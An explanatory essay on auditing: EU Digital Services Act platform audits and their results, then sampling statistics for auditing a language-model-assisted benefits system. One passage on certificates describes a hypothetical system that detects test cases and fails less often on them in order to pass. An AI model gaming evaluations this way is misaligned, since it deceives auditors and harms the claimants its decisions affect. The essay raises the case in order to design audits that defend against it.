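The auditor may rely on samples, and the platform may not interfere with the sampling. A sample must represent the whole audit period and, where appropriate, take account of changes to the service, personalisation, and groups such as children and minorities. The auditor must justify the sample's size and selection method in the audit report. The European Commission sets no minimum sample size or confidence level.

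Personalisation makes sampling harder because two users of the same platform may see different things. The regulation's preamble suggests sampling separately from the groups that personalisation creates, or stating a margin of error and explaining why it is acceptable. For example, a platform might moderate posts well in English and badly in Maltese, and a single sample of 60 decisions would probably include no Maltese ones. Separate samples can be expensive, though, because taking 60 decisions in each of the EU's 24 official languages would mean checking 1,440 decisions for one obligation.

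For every obligation, the auditor has to test the platform's internal controls and carry out analytical procedures. Tests of the platform itself, including its algorithms, are compulsory only if the auditor has reasonable doubts about compliance or considers such tests necessary. The preamble gives examples of what they could involve:

- reproducing the platform's own accuracy figures
- running the system in a simulated environment
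- collecting data from the live service
- trying to make the system fail.

A DSA auditor who has no doubts about a recommender system, the software that chooses what each user sees, can reach a conclusion without testing the system.

### Three conclusions and one opinion

For each obligation, the auditor reaches a conclusion of *positive*, *positive with comments* or *negative*. Comments may suggest improvements or question the platform's benchmarks, but the auditor must still be satisfied that the platform complied. A negative conclusion requires reasonable assurance that the platform did not comply. An auditor who cannot reach any of these conclusions must explain why.

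Many samples would be inconclusive. Suppose an auditor tolerates a 5% failure rate in the handling of complaints, examines 60 of them, and accepts a 5% risk of error in either direction. The auditor can reach a positive conclusion only if there are no failures. A negative conclusion requires at least seven, because a platform with a true failure rate of 5% would produce seven or more only 3% of the time. With one to six failures, the auditor has reasonable assurance of neither compliance nor non-compliance, and has to examine more complaints or report no conclusion.

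A single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. The DSA rules have no equivalent of the financial auditor's qualified opinion.

The platform chooses and pays its auditor. *Beyond Self-Reporting* (Zornetta, 2026) describes the safeguards. The auditor must not have sold the platform other services in the previous 12 months, may not charge a fee that depends on the result, and may not serve for more than ten years in a row. The regulation's report template has fields for the name and duties of everyone on the audit team, and a signature block where each signatory states which organisation they sign for and what they are responsible for.

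The regulation requires each audit to assess whether the previous year's audit followed the rules, instead of creating an equivalent of the PCAOB's inspections. If the same firm did both audits, it must explain how it stayed objective.

### Results of the first two rounds

The first 19 audit reports came out in late 2024. By Albert's count in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, three accounting firms wrote 17 of them. EY audited ten services, Deloitte four and KPMG three. X, formerly Twitter, hired FTI Consulting, and Wikipedia hired Holistic AI, a smaller specialist firm. The table shows some of the results Zornetta collected.

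| Service (auditor) | Compliant | Partly compliant | Not compliant | No conclusion: under investigation | No conclusion: other reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AliExpress (KPMG) | 40 | 19 | 0 | 19 | 0 |
| Booking.com (Deloitte) | 33 | 0 | 17 | 0 | 30 |
| Facebook (EY) | 47 | 5 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| TikTok (KPMG) | 53 | 11 | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| Wikipedia (Holistic AI) | 77 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X (FTI) | 72 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
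| YouTube (EY) | 62 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The large accounting firms were not uniformly lenient. Deloitte found Booking.com non-compliant on 17 obligations, almost twice as many as FTI found at X.

The regulation has no "partly compliant" category, but some auditors have in effect added one. EY's audit of Google Play (Google, 2025) includes partial compliance in its key to the results, labelled "negative – except for", and EY calls its overall opinion "Qualified (Negative)". This is equivalent to a qualified opinion in a financial audit. The added category helps readers distinguish a small lapse from a serious one, but it makes the statistics depend on who does the counting. KPMG counts Wikipedia as the only service with no negative conclusions in the first round, while the table has zeros for several others, probably because it records their "except for" conclusions as partial compliance.

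KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compares the two rounds of audits. KPMG is one of the auditors, so it is partly describing its own work.

| | First round (2024) | Second round (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Services with a published report | 19 | 23 |
| Positive conclusions | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative conclusions | 11% | 6% |
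| Negative overall opinions | 16 of 19 | 19 of 23 |

Readers learn very little from the overall opinion, because a single negative conclusion makes it negative. If a platform has 60 obligations and each has an independent 6% chance of a negative conclusion, the chance of a negative overall opinion is 98%. Only Stripchat, a live video site for adults, received a fully positive opinion.

The fall in negative conclusions is also weaker evidence of improvement than it looks. The percentages in each column add up to 100%, so they exclude every obligation on which the auditor reached no conclusion. X went from nine negative conclusions to none, but its new auditor left ten obligations unassessed. Wikipedia kept the same auditor and went from no negative conclusions to the highest share of any service.

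The most difficult obligation in the second round was Article 16(5), which requires platforms to tell people who report illegal content, without undue delay, what they decided and how to challenge the decision. The conclusion was negative in 43% of the audit reports, up from 15% a year earlier. Negative conclusions also rose from zero to 23% on the duty to prioritise reports from *trusted flaggers*, organisations with recognised expertise in spotting illegal content. They fell from about 63% to 19% on public advert archives, and disappeared for recommender systems.

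Auditors reached no conclusion on researchers' access to public data in 24% of reports, on the assessment of *systemic risks* in 18%, and on the protection of children in 14%. Systemic risks are a platform's possible harms to society, such as threats to fundamental rights, elections or public health.

These percentages count platforms, so they do not show how many individual notices were late or missing. How many an auditor will accept depends on its materiality threshold. The first obligation in BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025) is to give public authorities a single point of contact. BDO checked that X had posted a link to one and applied no threshold "given the nature of this obligation", which is reasonable because a platform either has a contact point or does not. But a platform that sends millions of notices will inevitably send some late, and the law does not specify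 how many late notices are acceptable.

### One obligation from test to opinion

Article 27(3) requires platforms that offer several ways of ranking content to let users choose between them at any time. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared how auditors tested this obligation in the first round of audits.

KPMG could not determine whether choosing an option on TikTok had changed the recommendations appropriately throughout the audit period. It needed evidence about every change TikTok had made to its recommender systems in that time, and it could not get enough. Solarova and colleagues report that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors acknowledged limits of this kind, and one negative conclusion is enough to make the overall opinion negative.

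KPMG treated missing evidence much as a financial auditor treats a missing voucher, as a deviation. This fits the DSA rules less well, because missing evidence does not give reasonable assurance that TikTok broke the law. Reporting no conclusion would have been closer to the text of the rules.

EY tested the same obligation at three other platforms. At YouTube, it compared recommendations before and after changing the options and found that the user's choice influenced them. At Facebook and Instagram, it checked that the option existed and was easy to reach. All three platforms got better results than TikTok, whose auditor tested whether the options had worked all year.

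EY's comparison at YouTube is close to a test of one, but a recommender system treats each user differently, and engineers update it constantly. A successful test on one account in June is therefore weak evidence of how the system treats another account in October.

In the Google Play report that Google published, EY also gives no assurance about how the company designs, runs or monitors its algorithms. Holznagel, in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, finds similar wording in first-round reports by EY, KPMG and Deloitte, and compares it to a white flag. This limit is defensible for an obligation like Article 27(3), since an auditor can check that a setting works without vouching for the whole system. It is much harder to defend for systemic risks, because the design of the recommender system is one of the main things a platform has to assess.

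### Benchmarks that platforms set themselves

The DSA contains many terms that need interpretation, such as "timely", "frequently" and "reasonable certainty". Platforms give auditors their own benchmarks, and the auditors have to define their criteria based on these. EY agreed in its contract with Meta, Facebook's owner, not to give opinions on legal interpretation. Holznagel found no instance in the Facebook audit where EY interpreted the law for itself or called Meta's reading insufficient.

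The benchmarks can be lenient. Facebook defines a timely decision on a complaint as one made within 72 hours. The DSA requires platforms to suspend users who frequently post clearly illegal content, and Facebook sets the threshold at seven violations in a year, which lead to a 24-hour block. Platforms may not show adverts based on profiling to users they know with reasonable certainty to be children. Meta judges this by the age the user has stated, so an audit against that benchmark would find nothing wrong with showing such adverts to a 12-year-old who claims to be 20.

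Financial accounts also contain management's judgements, but management has to follow accounting rules that someone else wrote. A platform that writes its own benchmark can comply by choosing an easy one. Publishing the benchmarks is still useful because regulators and the public can now see that Facebook's limit is seven and argue for a lower one.

Zornetta recounts that during the consultation on the regulation, large audit firms warned against leaving the criteria to auditors. They argued that results would be hard to compare and that auditors' independence could suffer, since an auditor would both write and apply the standard. One respondent proposed limited assurance instead. The Commission preferred to leave room for good practice to develop.

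Holznagel replies that the law itself is the criterion and that auditors have to interpret it, as lower courts do, even if they disagree with each other. This is persuasive for a term like "timely", where an auditor can pick a number of hours and defend it. It is less persuasive for a platform's effect on public debate, which there is no agreed way to measure. A lack of criteria is a reason to withhold a conclusion rather than give a favourable one, but in the second round, 77% of conclusions on the main duty to assess systemic risks were positive, with or without comments.

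According to Albert, auditors could be so positive in the first round because they mostly checked procedures, such as whether a platform had a documented process and had linked each risk to a safeguard. For example, platforms have to assess risks before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. At least three auditors recommended clearer policies on when to do this, but did not say whether a particular launch should have had an assessment.

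Methods also vary between auditors. KPMG (2025) found that the first reports generally had the same structure, and most auditors used the IAASB's standard for assurance on subjects other than historical accounts. The auditors of X and Wikipedia did not use it. In the second round, some reports listed the testing method for every obligation, while others listed it for only some.

Auditors are gradually getting more written criteria. In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on the duty to protect children. They rule out relying on a user's stated age, and KPMG expects them to become the main benchmark for that duty. Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* adds that the third round of audits, for 2025–26, also covers a code of conduct on disinformation.

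### X changes its auditor

In December 2023 the Commission opened an investigation into X that included its handling of systemic risks. FTI still audited X's obligations on those risks and reached negative conclusions on two of them. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommender system, content moderation, advertising and use of data affected the risks. X also treated its policy of leaving more borderline posts up but showing them to fewer people only as a safeguard, although it could also increase risk.

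The published version of FTI's audit of X, *Independent Audit Article 37 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 (Digital Services Act)* (2024), omits obligations for which FTI lacked enough evidence to give any level of assurance.

X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risks, citing the investigation, the uncertain meaning of the law, and the possibility that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It hired BDO for the second round. BDO belongs to the European Contact Group, an association of large audit firms. In its guidance, the group advises auditors in many cases not to give a conclusion on an obligation that the Commission is investigating. Of the 19 services with two rounds of reports, only X and AliExpress changed auditors.

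BDO lists 75 applicable obligations.

| What BDO did | Obligations |
|---|---|
| Gave a positive conclusion, with or without comments | 51 |
| Checked only the design of X's processes, because X reported no relevant events | 14 |
| Gave no conclusion because of the Commission's investigation | 10 |

The 14 obligations in the second row include suspending users who frequently post clearly illegal content. X reported no such suspensions in about ten months. This could mean that X had no such users, or that it failed to suspend them. An auditor who relies on the list of suspensions cannot tell which, just as a company auditor cannot find unrecorded debts by sampling the ledger. To test whether the list is complete, an auditor would have to start from removed posts and look for repeat offenders.

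BDO called its overall opinion on X "'Negative' (Qualified)", although it had reached no negative conclusions. It said the opinion would have been positive with comments if not for the ten unassessed obligations. In the same round, the auditor of Facebook and Instagram gave no overall opinion because many investigations were still open. BDO accepts responsibility for its work only to X, unless it agrees otherwise in writing.

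The audit firms argue that the Commission may hold important evidence they have not seen. Albert suspects that they also fear legal trouble if the Commission later contradicts them. The fear has some basis, since FTI concluded that X gave researchers the required access to public data, while the Commission preliminarily found that it did not.

But reasonable assurance has always allowed for the possibility that later evidence will prove the auditor wrong. Under the audit risk model, an investigation is a sign of higher risk, which calls for more testing. The DSA rules likewise require tests when there are doubts about compliance. EY acknowledged that Facebook had cooperated fully with its requests about the investigation, so lack of access was not the problem. Holznagel finds nothing in Article 37 that allows auditors to skip these obligations.

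X was free to change auditors, and a new firm can bring a fresh view, but a platform can also avoid unwelcome conclusions by replacing a critical auditor with one whose policy is to stay silent. American listed companies that change auditors must report recent disagreements with the previous one, while the DSA audit rules contain no similar requirement.

### Testing what users experience

Critics want auditors to look less at documents and more at what platforms do. EY tested Facebook's duty to confirm receipt of reports of illegal content by inspecting one submission, and saw that a confirmation followed automatically. One submission may be enough to test an automatic message if Facebook's general IT controls work, but it would not be enough to test the decision on a report, which may depend on a moderator or a classifier.

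Holznagel suggests testing platforms by sending them a substantial number of reports and checking how they respond, as was done under an earlier German law. If an auditor submitted 60 reports and got a prompt and properly explained decision on every one, the failure rate for similar reports would probably be below 5%. The reports would have to be realistic enough that the platform did not recognise them as a test.

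Other researchers propose *content sampling*, in which the auditor draws a sample of posts for a particular risk, such as illegal hate speech, and has legal experts assess each one. But illegal content may be rare. If one post in 10,000 is illegal, a random sample of 1,000 has a 90% chance of containing none. Sampling views instead of posts would favour widely seen posts, as monetary unit sampling favours large debts. A targeted search would find more illegal posts, but the auditor could not project the result to the whole platform.

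Solarova and colleagues recommend *algorithmic auditing*, in which software imitates users and records how the platform responds. An auditor could test the ban on profiling children for adverts by creating accounts for children and adults with different interests and comparing the adverts they receive. For Article 27(3), the auditor could compare pairs of accounts that differ only in the ranking option. An auditor can repeat such tests after every update, which helps with the problem KPMG had at TikTok. But simulated users are not a random sample of real users, so a low failure rate among 60 simulated accounts does not establish an upper limit on the rate among real users.

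### Plans for auditing frontier AI companies

American developers of the most advanced AI models have also agreed to hire outside auditors, but on much vaguer terms. On December 3, 2026, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX would form internal safety teams and hire auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

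The companies will therefore hire their auditors a month before the standards are due. The deadlines also leave open what level of assurance is required, how independent the auditors must be and who signs the result. If no level is required, a company could commission a review that ends with "nothing has come to our attention" and still truthfully say that an outside auditor had examined its controls.

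State lawmakers have considered more detailed terms. California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance with its safety rules, and the lead auditor to sign the report. SB 53, a narrower law that Newsom signed in 2025, requires large developers to publish a safety framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but it does not require an audit. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, also relies heavily on safety plans that the companies write themselves.

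An auditor could use such a plan as the criterion and check whether the company followed it. This would be easier than judging whether a model is safe, but it would have the same weakness as the platforms' benchmarks. A company could hardly fail if it had promised only to evaluate its models "carefully" before release, rather than to run a particular test with a stated pass mark.

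## Applying the method to millions of automated decisions

Neither the EU's rules on platform audits nor the White House accord specifies how many decisions an auditor must check. To see what different numbers would achieve, take a hypothetical agency whose software decides 10 million benefit claims a year. The software uses a language model to read claimants' payslips and tenancy agreements, so the auditor can't rely on testing a single decision and has to check a sample.

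The auditor draws 300 decisions at random, and an experienced caseworker works out each claim from scratch. If all 300 are right, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 1% on the error rate, at 95% confidence. Across 10 million decisions, a 1% error rate would mean 100,000 wrong decisions.

| Reviews, all without error | Upper limit | Wrong decisions that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
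| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |

If each review takes an hour, 30,000 reviews would keep about 18 people busy for a year. An agency of this size can staff that, since it would be rechecking only 0.3% of its decisions. A lender that makes 30,000 decisions a year would have to recheck well over half of them to reach the same limit.

### Errors concentrated in one group

Suppose the software fails to match wage records for people with an apostrophe in their surname, and refuses all their claims. They make up 0.1% of claimants, or 10,000 people. The chance that a random sample of 300 contains none of them is 0.999^300, or 74%. Such a sample would still correctly indicate that the overall error rate is low.

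deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, calculated the odds for a less extreme case. A system fails 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of cases, and 2% of the time for everyone else. The auditor wants to show that the failure rate is below 5%. An audit of 400 random cases passes the system 85% of the time. A larger audit is no help to the group: with 1,600 cases the system almost always passes, because its overall failure rate of 2.1% is comfortably below the threshold.

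Those figures are theoretical, but researchers have found the same pattern in medical data. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) examines forecasts for Alzheimer's patients. Each forecast gives a range, and the ranges should contain the true result for a stated share of patients. They did so overall, but in 57 of 68 combinations of high-risk group, model and confidence level, they contained the true result for less than the stated share of the high-risk group.

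The remedy is stratified sampling, with a separate sample for each group. deVadoss says a guarantee for the 1% group would take 31,200 reviews, because an auditor would need that many random cases to collect 312 from the group. But the agency records surnames, so its auditor can list the 10,000 claimants whose surnames contain apostrophes and draw 300 of them directly. The larger number of reviews is needed only when nobody can tell who belongs to a group without opening the file.

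The number of reviews needed grows with the number of groups. Testing each of 50 groups against a 1% limit takes 15,000 reviews, or 300 per group. Each test also has a 5% risk of passing a group with a 1% error rate, so if ten groups had that error rate, the chance that at least one would pass is about 40%. Keeping the risk of any such mistake to 5% across all 50 groups takes about 690 reviews per group, or 34,500 in total. Testing combinations of characteristics takes even more reviews, because ten yes-or-no characteristics, such as whether a claimant rents or has children, produce 1,024 combinations, and 300 reviews of each would come to about 307,000.

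The auditor also has to choose the right groups to test, and few would think to check for apostrophes. *KAISEN* (2026), on clinical risk models, gives three explanations for a group audit that finds no disparity: there is none, the auditor tested the wrong characteristics, or the group was too small to tell. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) recommends shifting checks towards small populations and rare situations as results come in, because random evaluation seldom detects harm there.

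Full-population testing can narrow the search. The agency can compare refusal rates across every characteristic it records, for all 10 million claims, without reviewing any of them. A group with a 100% refusal rate would stand out. If a fault raised a group's refusal rate from 10% to 12%, the agency could not tell from the rates alone whether the cause was a fault or a difference in who was entitled. Caseworkers would have to review a sample from the group to find out.

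### Reviewers who make mistakes

The calculation so far assumes that caseworkers recognize every wrong decision they review. If they catch only 80% and find no errors in a sample of 300 claims, the upper limit is 1% for the errors they can detect and 1.25% (1% divided by 0.8) for all errors. Across 10 million decisions, the difference allows another 25,000 wrong ones. The auditor can bring the limit back to 1% by having 375 claims reviewed instead of 300, provided the caseworkers still find no errors.

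The 80% detection rate is itself an estimate. If the auditor plants 60 known errors in the caseworkers' files and the caseworkers catch 48, their true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 70%, which would raise the limit to 1.4%.

Caseworkers may also reject decisions that were right. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, give a correction for both kinds of mistake. Applied to error rates, it is

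true error rate = (reported error rate − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

If 1% of decisions are wrong, and caseworkers catch 80% of those but also reject 2% of the right ones, they will report an error rate of about 2.8%. The formula converts this back to 1%, but only if the auditor knows both of the caseworkers' error rates. Having caseworkers review more claims does not remove uncertainty about those rates.

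No formula can correct for mistakes that the reviewers share with the software. Caseworkers who review decisions may rely on the same agency manual as the programmers, and if it misstates the law, they will confirm the wrong decisions. Some reviewers should therefore come from outside the agency and work from the law itself.

Software can make reviewers more accurate. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports an experiment on court cases in which the defendant has not responded. Reviewers with an AI assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate and 24–34% faster than those without one.

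### AI reviewers checked by people

The agency could also have a second AI model review thousands of decisions, using people only to measure how reliable that model is. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a test for certifying language models. People label a small sample of answers, and the researchers use those labels to estimate what share of bad answers the AI judge catches and what share of good ones it wrongly flags. They then calculate what share of all answers the judge would flag if the failure rate were exactly at the limit. The model being tested passes if the judge flags a smaller share than that, by a margin that allows for the uncertainty in the human sample.

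Feng and colleagues simulated the test with 100 human labels, 10,000 AI labels and a tolerated failure rate of 25%. If the AI judge was good enough, the test passed acceptable models more often than a test that used only the human labels.

A benefits agency would want a much lower limit on the error rate, and the method works badly at low limits. Suppose the AI reviewer catches 90% of wrong decisions and wrongly flags 5% of right ones. It will flag 5% of all decisions if the software never errs, and 5.85% if the software is wrong 1% of the time. To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to know the rate of false flags very precisely, which takes about 1,800 human reviews of correct decisions, however many decisions the AI reviews. The auditor could have reached the same limit by having people review 300 decisions directly.

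Choi and colleagues found that AI judging seldom saves human work, even when errors are common. They had eight models check each other's answers to multiple-choice questions, giving 56 pairings on each of two benchmarks. AI judging reduced the number of human labels needed in six pairings on a text benchmark and in none on a benchmark with images. The best pairing needed about a third fewer labels than direct checking. In another pairing, the judge was right 84% of the time, but using it took four times as many human labels as direct checking.

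Newer models will probably be better judges, but high accuracy is not enough, because a reviewer has to be able to tell wrong decisions from right ones. If 1% of the agency's decisions are wrong, an AI reviewer that approves everything is right 99% of the time but catches none of the errors.

AI is more useful for choosing which decisions people should review. Suppose the same AI reviewer screens all 10 million decisions, of which 100,000 are wrong. It flags 585,000, of which about 15% are wrong. If caseworkers review 600 decisions at random, they will find about six errors, and their estimate of the total number of errors will typically be off by about 41,000. If they instead review 300 flagged and 300 unflagged decisions, they will find about 46 errors, and their estimate will typically be off by about 22,000. Poor predictions waste effort but do not bias the estimate, because the auditor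 still samples at random within each group. The method that Shekhar and colleagues designed for ledgers also stays unbiased when predictions are poor.

The upper limit improves much less. Even if all 300 sampled unflagged decisions are right, up to 1% of the other 9.4 million could be wrong, which would affect 94,000 people. AI screening therefore helps the agency find and count errors, but it helps much less in showing that errors are rare.

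*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that adjusts which cases it selects as the labels come in, and sends people the cases whose labels are hardest to predict. On a dataset of people's preferences between chatbot answers, the method needed about 870 human labels, compared with 1,100 for the best rival method. The resulting interval was ten percentage points wide, so this saving too comes from a setting where errors are far from rare.

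A second model's agreement cannot replace the human sample, because the two models may make the same errors. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) reports that one AI model agreed with all 40 judgements it reviewed, but does not call this verification.

The agency can also use AI to correct decisions before it pays anyone. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated this for SNAP, the American food assistance programme. In the simulation, AI flags possible mistakes, a statistical model ranks the cases by risk, and staff check the flagged details first. This brought 26 of 27 states and districts below the 6% error rate at which cost-sharing starts. Reviewing cases by risk score alone brought 25 below that rate and typically cost about seven times as much.

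Part of that advantage comes from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumes that checking a flag takes five minutes and corrects a real error 80% of the time, while an ordinary check of one part of a case takes ten minutes and succeeds half the time. No state has yet shown that AI can flag errors this well. The simulation also leaves out wrongful refusals, and Chohlas-Wood warns that false flags could lead to burdensome requests for documents.

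### New versions of the model

A sample spread over the whole year can miss a bad version of the software. If a faulty update ran for one day and got every claim wrong, it would affect about 27,000 people, and a random sample of 300 claims from the year would have a 44% chance of including none of them. The auditor should therefore sample each version separately and start soon after each update. If the auditor uses confidence limits that stay valid as the sample grows, caseworkers can review some decisions every day and stop as soon as the evidence is clear.

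An update can also make software more accurate overall while causing new errors for many people. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, trained language models on one subject and measured how their answers changed on others. After one model's medical training, its accuracy on other subjects rose by 1.1 percentage points, but 7.7% of those answers switched between right and wrong. About 4.4% must have gone from wrong to right, and 3.3% from right to wrong. At the agency, the same 3.3% would mean wrong decisions for 330,000 people whose cases the old version would have decided correctly.

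*A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compares two kinds of model using data on more than 250,000 critical-care admissions. It similarly warns that models with comparable overall performance can disagree about the same patients. For the smaller groups it examined, the data were too sparse to tell how serious the disagreement was.

Usama and Qadir propose that developers declare in advance which cases an update is meant to change. The developer then compares the old and new versions only on the other cases, which requires no human reviewers. With a suitable training method, a few hundred to a few thousand cases were enough to show that at most 5% of the other decisions had changed. For the agency, that could be up to 500,000 changed decisions, so it would need a stricter limit and more cases. The method does not work for free text,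 such as the letters that explain decisions, because processing requests in different batches was enough to change the substance of 11–21% of an unchanged model's open-ended answers.

If the agency buys its model as a service, the provider decides when the model changes. Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had commercial models choose how much to invest in start-ups whose founders differed only in name and university. Of four models tested in September 2025, one was still available in the same way a year later. It still favoured founders from elite universities, but their advantage had shrunk by about a fifth. Providers promised zero to six months' notice of changes and missed the promised period in both cases Facchini could check.

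Facchini recommends that every response carry a record of the model version and that each change trigger a new audit. *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), which concerns industrial machinery, adds the low-effort precaution of replaying a set of recorded cases on every update before accepting it.

### Claims with no agreed right answer

Two experienced assessors may disagree about whether a claimant with chronic pain can reliably walk 200 metres. If assessors disagree about 10% of such claims, even ideal software will appear wrong in roughly 10% of reviews, and a larger sample will not bring the limit down to 1%. Choi and colleagues conclude that an auditor generally cannot recover the true error rate from one human label per case without knowing how reliable the labels are.

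The auditor can have two assessors decide each claim independently, and count an error only if both disagree with the software. Financial auditors similarly accept any estimate within a reasonable range. But this test hides a tendency to decide borderline claims one way. Suppose 400,000 claims a year are borderline and assessors would grant half of them. Software that refused all 400,000 might never make a decision that both assessors rejected, yet 200,000 fewer people would get the benefit. So the auditor also has to compare how often the software and the assessors grant borderline claims.

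### A threshold for harm to people

Financial auditors compare the total error in money with a materiality threshold. Suppose the agency wrongly refuses 50,000 people a benefit worth $3,000 a year, and overpays other claimants by the same total of $150 million. Its total spending is correct, but an overpayment to one person does not make up for a refusal to another, so the auditor needs a separate limit for each kind of error. Official payment-error rates mostly omit wrongful refusals.

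The auditor also has to decide whether the limit is a percentage of all decisions or of refusals. If the agency refuses 1 million claims a year, the 50,000 wrongful refusals are 0.5% of all decisions but 5% of refusals. A random sample of 300 decisions would contain only about 30 refusals, so the auditor should sample refusals separately.

Counting people treats all wrongful refusals as equal, although one that the agency reverses in three days does less harm than one that leads to an eviction. A threshold could instead count people who went more than, say, four weeks without money they were owed. Some errors, such as refusing a claim because of the claimant's religion, should matter even if there is only one, just as a small misstatement can matter in an audit if it conceals an unlawful transaction.

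Someone then has to choose the numbers. Materiality depends on how much error the readers of accounts can tolerate, but the people whom a benefits system harms are not the ones reading its audit report. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose that a public authority set the acceptable failure rate openly before anyone tests the system. This would stop developers from choosing their own benchmarks the way online platforms do. Levy and Perl compare the rate to a speed limit, which implies that society accepts some accidents.

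Levy and Perl's proposed test suits the agency less well. It starts from cases that a model classifies correctly and measures how often small changes, such as glare in a photograph, make it fail. Software that consistently refused everyone with an apostrophe could pass, because the test would leave those cases out. Their example is a car's emergency braking system, which has a limit of one failure in a billion hours. Proving a rate of one in a billion by the 3/n rule would take 3 billion clean cases, so the test has to rely on assumptions about how the model's scores vary. They also state that the certificate does not cover fairness or explanations.

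### What a certificate would have to state

deVadoss proposes a certificate that is closer to an audit opinion. It names a fixed version of the system, the mix of cases, the failure limit, the level of confidence, an expiry date and what the organisation will do if the certificate lapses. The agency's might state that fewer than 1% of refusals by version 7 were wrong, at 95% confidence, on this year's mix of claims, and that caseworkers will take over if monitoring shows that this is no longer true.

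One of deVadoss's calculations shows how such a certificate could go wrong. A system with a 6% failure rate detects test cases and fails 60% less often on them. This gives it a 74% chance of passing a test with a 5% failure limit, compared with 0.2% if it could not detect test cases. The agency's auditor avoids this by sampling real decisions after the software has made them.

The other calculation covers organisations that repeatedly seek a new certificate. Each simulation ran for 24 rounds, and in some rounds the system was exactly at the failure limit. Repeating the same test wrongly certified at least one of those systems in 23% of simulations. Making the test stricter each time cut this to 1%, but then only 21% of acceptable systems passed.

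If the agency cannot meet its limits for every claim, it can automate only the kinds of claim for which it has enough evidence. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) uses expert evaluations to choose a rule for releasing AI answers without review, with a guaranteed limit on errors among those answers. *Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (2026) applies random expert checks to AI labels of cell types, and lets up to 70% of cells skip review while controlling the error rate for each type. This second guarantee holds in the long run, so it does not limit the errors in any one month.

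*When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) sets separate limits on approving fraudulent payments and on blocking honest ones. Deng also proves that past checks cannot certify current decisions without some assumption about how fast conditions change. In tests on three financial datasets, which used simulated audits and assumed that conditions did not change, software could decide 67–84% of transactions.

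Checking the software's decisions took up much of the time that automation saved. In one of the three datasets, staff had to review 43% of transactions, including 19% that the software had left to them and 24% that it had decided itself.

### Tracing a fault to everyone it affected

Software is in some ways easier to audit than caseworkers. A complete log shows what the software was given for every claim, while a caseworker's file may record the decision but not which documents the caseworker read.

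The auditor can also rerun past claims with only one detail changed. Changing the surname, for example, would reveal the problem with apostrophes. This test would work less well on a caseworker, who would probably remember the claim. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) uses tests of this kind to rank hiring decisions by their likely bias. Reviewing the top 5% found 55% of the harmed candidates, compared with 6% for a random selection. Calculating these figures required knowing who had been harmed, which an agency would not know. An agency could use the ranking to choose which decisions to review, but the ranking gives no upper limit on the harm among lower-ranked decisions.

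The biggest advantage comes after someone finds a fault. When a caseworker misreads a rule, the agency may never learn which other claims the mistake affected. But once it knows about the apostrophes, it can list all 10,000 people, rerun their claims on a corrected version and pay those who were entitled. The agency must have kept the old data, and people should check the new results, because the corrected version may also have faults. If a trained model goes wrong for reasons nobody can describe, the agency can only search for similar claims.

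Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how an automated error can spread widely and still be traced. From 2015, the government used software that averaged people's annual income over the year to claim that they had been overpaid benefits. The method was wrong for people whose earnings varied, and the software repeated the error across the country. But because the government could identify which debts relied on averaging, it could announce refunds for about 470,000 of them in 2020.

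### Reasons and appeals

Knowing that fewer than 1% of refusals are wrong does not show a claimant whether their own refusal is wrong, and the error rate may be much higher for people in their situation. To challenge the refusal, they need to know which facts and rules led to it. An audit does not give claimants notice with reasons or a chance to be heard, both of which the US Supreme Court required in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) before a state ends a recipient's welfare benefits.

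A claimant may also have facts that the auditor lacks. If the file on a refused claim mistakenly includes a former employer's wage record, a caseworker who rechecks the file will confirm the refusal, but the claimant can explain that they left the job in March.

*Beyond Explanation* (2026) catalogues legal and political challenges to algorithmic decisions, including 30 about government benefits, and records how much evidence the challengers could see. In Michigan, where software had falsely accused people of unemployment fraud, challengers got full access to the evidence and won $20 million. Challengers to Indiana's automated welfare system got no access, and their challenge failed. But California reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits without challengers having access. The catalogue isn't a random sample, so it can't be used to estimate the effect of access on a challenge's chance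 of success.

Appeals can also reveal faults that a sample misses. If only 2% of the 10,000 people with apostrophes in their names appeal, the agency will receive 200 appeals about the same problem, while a random sample of 300 decisions would probably contain none of these claimants. To notice the pattern, the agency has to record why each appeal succeeded and search its other decisions for the same cause.
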